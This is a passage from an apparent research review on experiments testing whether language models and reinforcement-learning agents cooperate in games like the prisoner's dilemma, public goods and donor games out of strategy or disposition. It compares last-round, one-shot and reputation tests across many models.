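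Hughes and colleagues applied a version of this reward, with each agent's income smoothed over time, to larger simulated worlds. In Cleanup, agents averse to having more than others did more of the unrewarded cleaning. In Harvest, agents can destroy a stock of apples by picking too fast. Agents averse to having less than others fired at those that overpicked, which restrained them.

Those weights came from the designers. Jane Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let an evolutionary process find the internal reward instead. Each agent learned its policy by reinforcement, while a separate network that generated part of its reward evolved more slowly. This seems closer to selfish incentives creating prosocial motives, but whether cooperation evolved depended on how the researchers arranged selection. It evolved when cooperative agents were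 more likely to meet each other, or when a whole group shared a reward network that was selected on the group's total return, but not when agents met at random and each reward network succeeded or failed with its own agent.

Kevin McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation. It expresses an agent's target division of reward as an angle, with 0° for concern only with its own reward, 45° for equal shares and 90° for concern only with others. The further the actual division is from the target, the more reward the agent loses. Agents trained in groups with mixed targets learned policies that generalised better than those of agents trained in uniform groups. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner later had agents learn an internal reward from a caregiver's feedback, so that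 this reward could keep operating after the feedback stopped.

These experiments show that learning algorithms can turn a prosocial reward into prosocial behaviour, which is useful to a designer who controls the reward. They offer little support for the claim that selfish reward creates prosocial values. As with the group-average reward described earlier, an agent with a high enough β loses none of the reward it is trained on when it cooperates with a cooperator. For the learning algorithm, this is the same as an ordinary agent cooperating because its partner will reciprocate. To test the stronger claim, a researcher would have to train agents on their own payoffs alone, in games where cooperation raises those payoffs, and then see whether they cooperate in games where it doesn't.

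### Predictions and ambiguous cues

The design that Peysakhovich and Rand used with people suits this test well. A researcher could train two sets of agents from the same starting point, one in games whose payoffs support cooperation and one in games whose payoffs do not, then freeze the agents' weights and test both sets on the same held-out one-shot games. If the view is right, the first set will cooperate more, including in games with different rules and with partners who cannot reciprocate. The difference between the sets matters more than how much either cooperates, because language models in particular may be generous from the start. Work by Delton and colleagues suggests that the difference should grow as the repeated games in training become longer or more valuable. If training continues on selfish reward, the first set should take longer to stop cooperating.

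The meaning of any of these results depends on how clearly agents can tell that the incentive is gone. People's generosity seems to depend partly on doubt about whether they are really anonymous. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* reports that people donate less when cues of true privacy are stronger, and Delton and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave less when the set-up made their anonymity obvious, but often not when they were only told they were anonymous. A reinforcement-learning agent can be certain that the incentive is gone if its inputs reliably mark the last round. A language model that reads "you will never meet this player again" may be much less certain, since the statement could be false or someone could be grading the answer. With the payoffs in the example from Delton and colleagues, a selfish agent should cooperate unless it is more than 94 percent sure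 that the statement is true.

Varying the chance of another round, as in the previous section's test, can also show whether an agent has a cooperative disposition or is only betting on another round, provided that it believes each value it is given. A selfish agent that is only betting should stop cooperating before the chance falls to zero, while an agent with a cooperative disposition should continue at zero.

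## The view that language models' play in games shows neither

On a third view, a language model's play in textbook games is evidence of neither a strategy nor a disposition. The model may be repeating an answer from its training text, reacting to the prompt's wording or misunderstanding the rules. It could still have a strategy or a disposition, but its play would not reveal which. This objection applies mainly to language models, since most reinforcement-learning agents have no training text to repeat.

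### Familiar games with unfamiliar payoffs

A researcher can test for recall by changing a well-known game so that the usual answer no longer earns the most points. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve open-weight models. In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In the altered version, a player who rejects gets 40 points, so one trying to earn the most points should reject any offer below 40. Each version used the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points. Only one model, the only one trained to reason, put its acceptance threshold where the new payoffs required. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold. All twelve models were small enough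 to run on a single consumer graphics card, so larger models may do better.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), average cooperation across five models varied by about 15 percentage points when every payoff was multiplied by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Neither a strategy nor a disposition obviously explains this variation, because the multiplication leaves the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) unchanged, and an agent that weighs its partner's points against its own still faces the same trade-off.

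Numerical payoffs may also prompt models to give a textbook answer. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to stories with the structure of a social dilemma. On average across 14 models, self-interested equilibrium play rose by 7.7 points, and choices that maximised everyone's total welfare fell by 10.6 points. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with no story at all, most models defected. But a selfish player would defect there too, and numbers make the gain from defecting easier to see, so these results are consistent with either calculation or recall.

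### An open future and a last round

Teo (2026) tried to separate the two in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps they reason ahead about others. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others, a level-1 player plays the best response to a level-0 player, and so on. Teo proposes that a language model retrieves a level it associates with the type of game and keeps using it, without inferring anything from the game in progress.

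The main test was a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 overall, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. Teo ran six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size came in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version.

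Some prompts announced ten rounds. Others stated that the game would continue after each round with probability 0.8, which is high enough to make contributing worthwhile for a selfish player. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens. A player who keeps everything gets 44 once, then 20 a round if the others stop contributing, so the threshold probability is 12/24, or 0.5. The instruction-tuned 32B model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the number of rounds was not fixed, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. Smaller models, and base models of every size, contributed about the same in both versions.

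When Teo added a line announcing the final round, the 32B model still gave its usual amount at every randomness setting except one, and that exception did not replicate. This is evidence against interpreting the model's other results as a strategy. Human contributions in this game fall by 0.91 tokens a round, whereas the models' average contributions rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

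The 32B model did respond to other parts of the prompt. Teo told it what the other players would give, in steps from 0 to 20 tokens, and it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they gave. The increase is 0.5 to 0.7 tokens for people who cooperate conditionally, and was only 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5B model. Teo concludes that the 32B model associates open-ended games with more cooperation but does not reason backwards from the end.

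A model with a cooperative disposition would also keep giving in the last round. It is harder to explain why a model that gives more when further rounds are possible would not give less when there are none. The prompt may have caused this, however. The example in Teo's appendix describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds and then announces the final one. It also asks only for a number, which left the model little room to reason. Teo notes that a benchmark of more capable models did find last-round defection. Varying the stated chance of another round in otherwise identical prompts would be a sharper test, because a model that only reacts to open-ended wording should give as much at 0.2 as at 0.8.

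### A horizon that nobody announced

A study can also go wrong because the researchers know something about the game that the players don't. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this problem in the first version of their paper, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, and published a correction. They had paired seven models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let them exchange messages before each choice.

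The first version of the paper described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, in which the players knew the upper limit. It used backward induction to set defection in every round as the benchmark, and scored the models' cooperation against it. In the raw records, however, every match lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompts gave the current round number but no information about when play would end.

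The models did not know that round 15 was the last. A selfish player who thought a sixteenth was likely enough had good reason to cooperate, so the benchmark did not apply, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew it. They now report the cooperation only as observed behaviour, at 94.5 percent of valid choices in the first two rounds and 89.5 percent in the last five. Those figures can't show whether the models would have cooperated in a round they knew to be the last.

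The audit also found a fault that had made one model look strategic. Kimi K2, a reasoning model, often used all of its 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned a blank answer. The software recorded each blank as a defection, and blanks made up 1,498 of the model's 1,920 choices. With these included, overall cooperation appeared to fall to 76 percent during the games, and the first version attributed "strategic defection timing" to Kimi K2.

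The error shows why removing an incentive tests an agent's cooperation only if the agent knows it is gone. If a researcher ends a game without warning, or hides a player's identity without telling the player, a selfish agent has the same reason to cooperate as before. Even a plain statement in the prompt may not be enough, because the model can overlook or doubt it.

### Moral wording

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) measured how much a moral setting changes play. Nine models played a neutral version and three moral versions of a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the moral versions, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully, rival AI companies could violate users' privacy, or rival manufacturers could sell a cheaper but polluting cleaner. The prompts set no goal. The opponent either always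 cooperated or always defected, so cooperating never increased the model's earnings.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
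| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine cooperated more in the moral versions, and GPT-4o more than tripled its rate, so a researcher's conclusion about GPT-4o would depend heavily on which version they used. But the moral versions also change the consequences of defecting, which breaks a contract, exposes users' data or pollutes. An agent that cares about others should take those harms into account. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Its two prompts have the same payoffs and ten rounds, but one describes the moves as cooperating and defecting, and the other describes them as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person.

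Backmann and colleagues also paraphrased some prompts for two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and cooperation changed by only 1.8 points on average. Results vary more with wording in some other models and games. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time under the original description and 65 to 67 percent under two plainer ones, while Claude Haiku stayed near 59 percent under all three. Only the original description used the word "bluff", so that word may have made GPT-4o-mini bluff less.

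People also react to wording. Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, review experiments in which people cooperated more in a "community game" than in an identical "Wall Street game", and gave less when the generous act was called "boost" instead of "donate". In their own analysis of 61 sets of dictator-game instructions, people gave more when the wording described giving more positively. They conclude that people's preferences depend partly on how an act is described. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a disposition to cooperate, but cooperating only where the prompt makes the moral stakes explicit is evidence against a general disposition.

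### How much the controls rule out

Researchers who think that play in games is informative can answer the sceptics in several ways. One is to hide what the game is. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves blue and yellow and never names the game in the prompt, though a model may still recognise the payoffs. Another is to look inside the model. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) does this with an open-weight model. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, it measures the model's estimates of how likely its opponent is to be an unconditional cooperator and how likely the opponent is to defect. If those estimates followed the opponent's moves and the model's choice followed the estimates, recall would be a poor explanation.

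Rewording often changes less than the sceptics would expect. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), turning a public goods game into a story about a community project left Llama-3.3-70B's contributions at 94 percent. The share of free-riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69 to 46 percent, but o1-mini remained far less cooperative than Llama. Bin Tareaf found that changes in presentation alone shifted play in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content did so in 56 of 111. However, one presentation change, listing two actions in the opposite order, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

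*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models were reasoning rather than relying on memorisation. Its grounds are that they faced opponents unlike any in their training text, played in distinct styles and explained how they were adapting. The unfamiliar opponents are some evidence of reasoning, but distinct styles could equally come from different post-training, and a model's explanation may not match what produced its choice.

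Models have had mixed results on comprehension checks. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), four open models answered 82 to 100 percent of questions about payoffs correctly, but 68 to 97 percent of questions about how often a player had chosen a given move. Models did better in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), which used a game where two players take turns either claiming the larger share of a growing sum or passing. Most models had a probability above 97 percent of passing a test written for human participants, and each model's play was stable across versions of the game and prompt.

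A model can understand the rules and still not act on them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their savings with a probability the researchers set. When that probability is zero, contributing reduces the giver's savings and helps nobody. Four of five models, each playing with copies of itself, contributed anyway. Several correctly identified which of two plans paid more at each level of risk, yet their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

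Giving that benefits no one is better evidence for the sceptics than a simple failure to cooperate or defect, because neither self-interest nor concern for the group explains it. The original prompt hinted at an equal split, and the models may have followed the hint. Huynh and colleagues tested removing the hint on its own only at positive levels of risk, not at zero risk. More neutral wording made little difference. But adding a sentence saying that only the player's own payoff mattered reduced zero-risk contributions in most models, so those models could respond to payoffs when told to care about them.

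Agreement across games is the most demanding check, and language models have done poorly on it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated more than people did in three different games, and kept cooperating as second mover even after the first mover had defected. But Backmann and colleagues recorded only 20 percent cooperation for GPT-4o in their neutral version, which counts against reading the earlier result as a disposition. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation likewise differed between studies, at 94 percent in one and 20 percent in the other. An incentive may explain part of that gap, because the Llama agents in the study with the higher figure almost always joined a group that could punish free-riders.

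### Controls and predictions

The failures above suggest what a valid test needs:

- The prompt should say plainly that the incentive is gone. A separate question, whose answer never enters the game, should check that the model knows this.
- A matched prompt should keep the incentive and differ only in the sentence that removes it.
- The game should have no familiar name, and its moves should have neutral labels in varying order.
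- Some payoff changes should reverse the best choice, and others, such as multiplying everything by ten, should leave it alone.
- One version should make the costly act useless to everyone. A model that gives there too is not giving in order to help.
- The prompt should set no goal, or the researchers should compare several, since an instruction to maximise points can settle the answer.
- The same model should play several games, including some it is unlikely to have read about.
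- Researchers should read the raw answers and exclude blank or truncated ones from the count of moves.

Under these controls, the three views predict different results for each way of removing an incentive.

| Test | Conditional strategy | General disposition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | Cooperation drops once the model knows that no round follows | Cooperation continues at a cost | The result changes with the wording of the announcement |
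| Anonymity | Cooperation drops when nobody can trace the act | Little change | The word "anonymous" matters more than whether anyone can trace the act |
| Power over partners | The model takes more once partners can't retaliate | The model still shares | The model gives the usual answer to a familiar game, and a new cover story changes it |
| One-sided giving | Nothing, if no one can repay or reward it | Gifts that grow as they help the recipient more | A stock amount, even when the gift helps nobody |
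| Further training on selfish reward | Cooperation stops where it no longer pays and survives where it does | Slower decay than in a comparison model without the cooperative training | Changes that don't carry over to a reworded game |
| New partners | Cooperation depends on whether the partner can and does reciprocate | Cooperation extends to partners who can't repay it | The same move for every partner, or moves that follow the partner's label |

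## Last rounds and one-shot games

Announcing a last round is the easiest of these tests to run, because the experimenter only has to say how long the game will be. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran this test on 25 models from seven developers. Some models kept cooperating in a round they could see was the last, while others stopped in that round.

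### Ten rounds, announced in advance

The study spans 38 standard games and about 827,000 decisions. Affonso classifies ten of the games as cooperation games: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games and three others, including one with a shared resource that collapses if the players take too much. The endgame results come from ten-round sequences of these games. Every prompt included the current round number and the total number of rounds. Players lacked this information in the study that Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected. The moves had neutral labels, such as J and F, which varied from game to game. The paper's sample prompt sets no goal.

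Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five games per pairing. Nine more expensive models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only the fixed strategies, with one game per pairing. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models faced 13 of these strategies, including tit for tat, Grim, constant defection and random play.

The table shows how often some of the models cooperated. The last two columns pool all rounds after the first.

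| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
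| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost exactly as one would expect if its cooperation were strategic. It cooperated in 54 percent of games in round nine and in none in round ten. The prompts for those two rounds differ only in the round number and one extra line of history, so they are nearly a matched pair. Against tit for tat, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects only in round ten earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout or defecting from round nine onwards. Affonso compares the pattern to the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation and exploits it at the end. But a simpler explanation is enough, which is that the model expects its partner to answer defection with defection.

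The collapse in Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation in round ten also counts against the sceptical view, at least for that model. Teo's largest Qwen model mostly gave its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round, but Gemini 3 Pro acted on the same kind of cue. It also didn't just repeat the textbook solution, which is to defect from the start. GPT-5 Nano came closer to that solution, cooperating less than 3 percent of the time in every round. A last-round test can't reveal much about GPT-5 Nano because it hardly cooperated in the earlier rounds.

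Sonnet 4.5 is harder to interpret because its cooperation roughly halved in the last round, which fits none of the three types of model Affonso defines. The first type cooperates more than half the time in round ten. The second cooperates more than half the time in round nine but less than 10 percent of the time in round ten. The third cooperates less than 20 percent of the time throughout.

The samples for the frontier models are small. The percentages for Opus 4.6 correspond to 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 of 72 in round ten, so the slight rise comes from a single game. If the games are independent, the margin of error on the last-round figure is about 11 percentage points. Even the low end of that range is far above Gemini 3 Pro's zero in 61 games. But with one game per pairing, nobody can tell how consistently a model treats a particular partner.

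Pooling ten games also makes last-round cooperation harder to interpret. In the shared-resource game, everyone gets nothing if the resource collapses, so even a selfish player has reason to hold back, and restraint in the last round is not evidence of a cooperative disposition. This probably does not explain most of Opus's cooperation, however, since both Gemini models scored zero in round ten on a similar mix of games.

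### Restraint near the end of a market game

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found a similar endgame effect in agents running on Gemini Pro. Their agents played a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In the two-player version, an agent that produces x while its rival produces y earns

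15x − x(x + y).

If each agent maximises its own profit given the other's output, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both cut output to 3.75, each earns about 28.1. But if only one cuts output to 3.75, the other can earn still more by producing 5.625. Cutting output is therefore equivalent to cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, although between real firms it would be collusion at their customers' expense.

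The agents began at an output of 5, and both had cut it to 3.75 by round five. When the researchers made one agent overproduce in round six, the other raised its output in response, then returned to 3.75 once the first cut back. In round nine, an agent raised its output to 4.5 even though its rival had not overproduced. In the final round, an agent produced 5.25, the most profitable reply to a rival producing 4.5.

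Yao and colleagues describe this restraint as a weight θ that an agent gives to its rival's profit. Leaving aside a separate term for matching the rival's output, they calculate it as

θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y.

At an output of 3.75 each, θ is 1, so the agent counts its rival's profit as much as its own. θ was 0.6 in round nine and zero in the final round. The model assumes that θ shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left, but the outputs suggest a later and steeper fall. In a ten-round game, the model would allow a θ of at most 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine, while the calculated values were 1 and 0.6. One would expect a late fall from a self-interested agent that limits its output while its rival can still respond.

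The result needs replication because Yao and colleagues do not report how many runs produced it. In their other game, where agents bid for shares of a resource, one prompt told the agents to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish exploitation. An agent with those instructions may bid low because the prompt recommends it.

Other models besides Gemini show the effect. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) report more defection near the end of repeated games. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese. In their public goods game, the players knew from the start that there would be ten rounds.

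### Does Opus value cooperation for its own sake?

Affonso suggests that cooperation is a "terminal value", something pursued for its own sake, for the Claude models that kept cooperating in round ten, the last round. As evidence, Affonso notes that the models' written reasoning in that round still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso also acknowledges that these models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

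The figures on reciprocity support a different reading. Suppose that a share s of the partners of Opus 4.6 had cooperated in round nine, and that Opus responded in round ten as it did on average over the whole game. Its rate of cooperation in round ten would then be

0.928s + 0.045(1 − s).

This equals the observed 56.9 percent when s is about 0.59. The calculation is not Affonso's, and the paper's tables do not give the partners' moves round by round. But 59 percent is a plausible share, because eight of the 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemmas, or 62 percent, do not normally defect first. Opus could have reached 57 percent just by playing tit for tat and ignoring that the game was about to end.

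The fit isn't perfect. Over the whole game, the partners of Opus 4.6 cooperated in 72 percent of the rounds that preceded one of its choices. If they had cooperated at that rate in round nine, the same formula would give 68 percent in round ten. Either the partners cooperated less late in the game, or Opus responded somewhat less to their cooperation. Affonso has published the data, so researchers can find out which by comparing how Opus responded to a cooperative partner in round ten and in earlier rounds.

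Reciprocity that ignores when the game will end explains the last-round figure just as well as valuing cooperation for its own sake does. It also explains why Opus cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after a defection, which valuing cooperation unconditionally does not. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the frontier Claude models cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated, but much less with one that always defected.

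Their behaviour towards the constant cooperator was not selfish strategy either, since cooperating in round ten lowered their score by 2 points and the partner had no chance to repay it. The models may value fairness, including withholding cooperation from those who defect. That would still be narrower than a cooperative disposition, which would extend to partners who have not earned cooperation. Alternatively, the models may have learned tit for tat from the extensive literature on it and applied it without considering when the game would end.

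Before the last round, Gemini 3 Pro was more like Claude than it appears in the table. Its 77.5 percent rate of cooperation after a partner cooperated includes round ten, when it never cooperated. Without that round, the rate would be about 87 percent, assuming its partners behaved in round nine as they did on average. Like Agents A and B, the two kinds of model behave similarly while the game continues but differ when they know the round is the last.

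Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and likens them to Grim because they almost never cooperate right after a partner defects. Tit for tat never does either, so telling the two strategies apart would require looking at how a model treats a partner that has defected and then gone back to cooperating. Llama 3.3 70B matches neither strategy. It cooperated 22 percent of the time after a defection and 14 percent after cooperation, which fits the sceptical view better than the other two.

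Differences between partners also complicate comparisons between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheaper models, cooperated 40 percent of the time overall, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.6. But Haiku also played against other language models, and its partners cooperated about half the time. If they had cooperated as often as Opus's partners, and Haiku had responded to them as it usually did, it would have cooperated about 51 percent of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training, which uses written principles to guide a model's behaviour, instilled cooperation as a value. Observing finished models cannot establish this, and cooperation also changed between successive models from the same developer.

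### The human figure for the last round

Affonso, citing Embrey and colleagues among others, reports that people cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of final rounds in fixed-length prisoner's dilemmas. The 57 percent for Opus is much higher, but Opus played fixed strategies that mostly do not defect first, whereas the people in such experiments usually play other people, many of whom may already have started defecting by the second-last round.

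As a rough estimate from the formula above, if only a fifth of its partners had cooperated in round nine, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated about 22 percent of the time in round ten, close to the human range. A fair comparison would have people and models face the same partners.

People's cooperation in single games also varies a lot between experiments. Affonso cites a review of many studies that found an average rate of about 37 percent. In the experiment by Dal Bó described below, people who knew they would play a partner only once cooperated about 10 percent of the time.

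### Games with no second round

In a last round, a player may still cooperate to repay what its partner did earlier. A single game with a stranger removes that motive as well. Tewolde and colleagues tested their models in four such games before adding any mechanism to support cooperation. These included a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns.

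The fourth was the traveler's dilemma. Two players each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus 2 dollars for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. If both name 5, each earns 5 dollars, but a player who names 4 against 5 earns 6. If each expects the other to undercut, each has a reason to go lower still, until both name 2.

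The benchmark tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games but free-rode about 80 percent of the time in the public goods game. The others defected consistently, usually in every game. Only a few explanations, all from Gemini with reasoning, gave trust or the group's welfare as a reason to cooperate.

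GPT-4o's cooperation is poor evidence of concern for others. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which the model identified one action as best whatever the other player did, but still chose at random so as to "stay unpredictable".

The near-total defection by the newer models in the benchmark mostly doesn't conflict with Affonso's results, because the two studies share only Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The benchmark did not include Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, the models that cooperated in more than half of Affonso's last rounds. Gemini 3 Flash sharply reduced its cooperation in Affonso's last round, which is consistent with the benchmark. The results conflict only for Sonnet 4.5, which cooperated in 32 percent of Affonso's last rounds but hardly ever in the benchmark's single games.

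The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, whereas Affonso's sample prompt doesn't include a goal.

Other differences may have contributed. Tewolde and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 reason before answering, while Affonso ran it without its thinking mode. In Affonso's last round, many of Sonnet's partners had a record of cooperating, whereas a stranger in a single game has no record. An instruction to be selfish does not always produce selfish play. GPT-4o cooperated more often in most of these single games than in the neutral games of Backmann and colleagues, which set no goal.

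An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the same single games with and without a selfish goal. Affonso planned to vary the goal in the prompt but did not do so at scale. Until someone runs that comparison, the benchmark shows that these models can recognise when cooperation does not benefit them. It also suggests that an ordinary instruction can override any inclination Sonnet 4.5 has to cooperate, which matters in practice because people who deploy agents usually give them goals.

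### Repetition with the same partner and with new ones

The same models cooperated much more when the game was likely to continue. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The models scored 0.07 in single games and 0.59 in games with the same partner and a continuation probability of 0.8. The strategic view predicts this, although the models were again prompted to maximise their own points.

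The score dropped to 0.32 when partners changed every round, even though each player could see its new partner's recent record. It was 0.23 when the record also covered how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, which neither a good reciprocator nor an altruist would do.

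In repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same partner, the models cooperated about equally when the probability of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This is consistent with the strategic view, because with the benchmark's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation can benefit a selfish player whenever that probability is above 0.5. With changing partners, however, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the strategic view predicts.

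### Fixed and random endings

A better test uses probabilities on both sides of the threshold. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, did this by giving six language models the instructions from Dal Bó's experiment on people. The payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10 put the threshold at 35/65, or about 0.54. Some games continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, determined by a die roll. Others had an announced length of one, two or four rounds, to match the average lengths of the games with a random ending.

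Players met each partner in only one match. The instructions also explained that a player's choices could not affect how later partners would behave, so nobody had a reputation to protect. The table shows average cooperation in each condition.

| Average number of rounds | People, fixed length | People, random ending | Models, fixed length | Models, random ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 9.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% |
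| 2 | 10.1% | 27.4% | 21.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 37.6% | 24.0% | 37.8% |

The two conditions in the first row are the same game, because a continuation probability of zero means exactly one round. People treated them alike, but the models cooperated 17 percentage points more in the condition with a random ending.

The models also cooperated more under a random ending in the longer games, by 17 points at two rounds and 14 at four. The gap was just as large when there could be no future rounds, so the description of the game, rather than the possibility of future rounds, may account for all of it. Zheng and colleagues likewise suggest that wording about the future prompted the models to cooperate. In people, the gap appeared only when the game could continue.

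Raising the continuation probability from 0.5 to 0.75 crosses the threshold. People's cooperation rose by 10 points, while the models' average hardly changed.

The two Claude models produced most of the gap in the one-round games. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5 percent of the time when told that there would be one round, and 100 percent when told that the continuation probability was zero. Given the size of the experiment, those rates correspond to 12 and 32 of 32 choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 25 to 62.5 percent. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected in nearly every one-round game under either description. DeepSeek-V3 responded more sensibly to the chance of another round. Its cooperation rose from 3 percent at a probability of zero to 23 percent at 0.5, although it fell to 13.5 percent at 0.75.

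The sceptics' prediction about announcements was right for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since two ways of ruling out a second round produced very different behaviour. Affonso's results for newer Claude models also call for caution, because Affonso announced the horizon in only one way. Zheng and colleagues' prompt told each model that it was an undergraduate taking part in a research project, so the models may have been imitating students. Each of their sessions also included all three game lengths, so behaviour from the longer games may have carried over into the one-round games.

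### Last rounds for reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent usually cannot read an announcement, so it needs an input that marks the last round. If the marker comes on during training, the agent can learn directly that defection earns more in the last round, and defection in the later test would show only that it had learned this. If the marker never comes on during training, the agent has no reason to connect it with the end of the game, and its reaction to the unfamiliar input may be arbitrary.

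One solution would be to teach the agent what the marker means in a different task, such as a solitary game where it learns to stop saving resources when the marker shows that the game is about to end. The experimenter would also train the agent in prisoner's dilemmas with random endings and the marker always off, then freeze its weights and turn the marker on. If the agent cooperated only to secure later rewards and could transfer what it knew about the marker, it should defect. If it kept cooperating, the experimenter would still have to rule out that it had failed to transfer that knowledge, for instance by checking that it stops saving when the marker comes on in a new solitary game.

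## Cooperation without observers, records or reputation

Even after the last round of a game, third parties may hear what an agent did and treat it accordingly. Researchers isolate this incentive with a game in which cooperating benefits an agent only through its reputation.

### The donor game

In each round of the donor game, also called the donation game, players meet in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or do nothing. The same two players never meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favour. A donor benefits from giving only if later partners find out about it and prefer to help those who give.

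Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, work out when this is enough. Suppose that players alternate between the two roles, that everyone sees every choice, and that donors help only recipients who have never refused anyone. A donor who gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. With a discount factor γ, the total is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

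A donor who refuses receives nothing from then on, so giving is worthwhile if γ is at least c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the threshold is 0.2. If nobody else learns of the choice, the donor's future income is the same either way, so the donor only loses c by giving. A known last round also removes the incentive to give, by backward induction.

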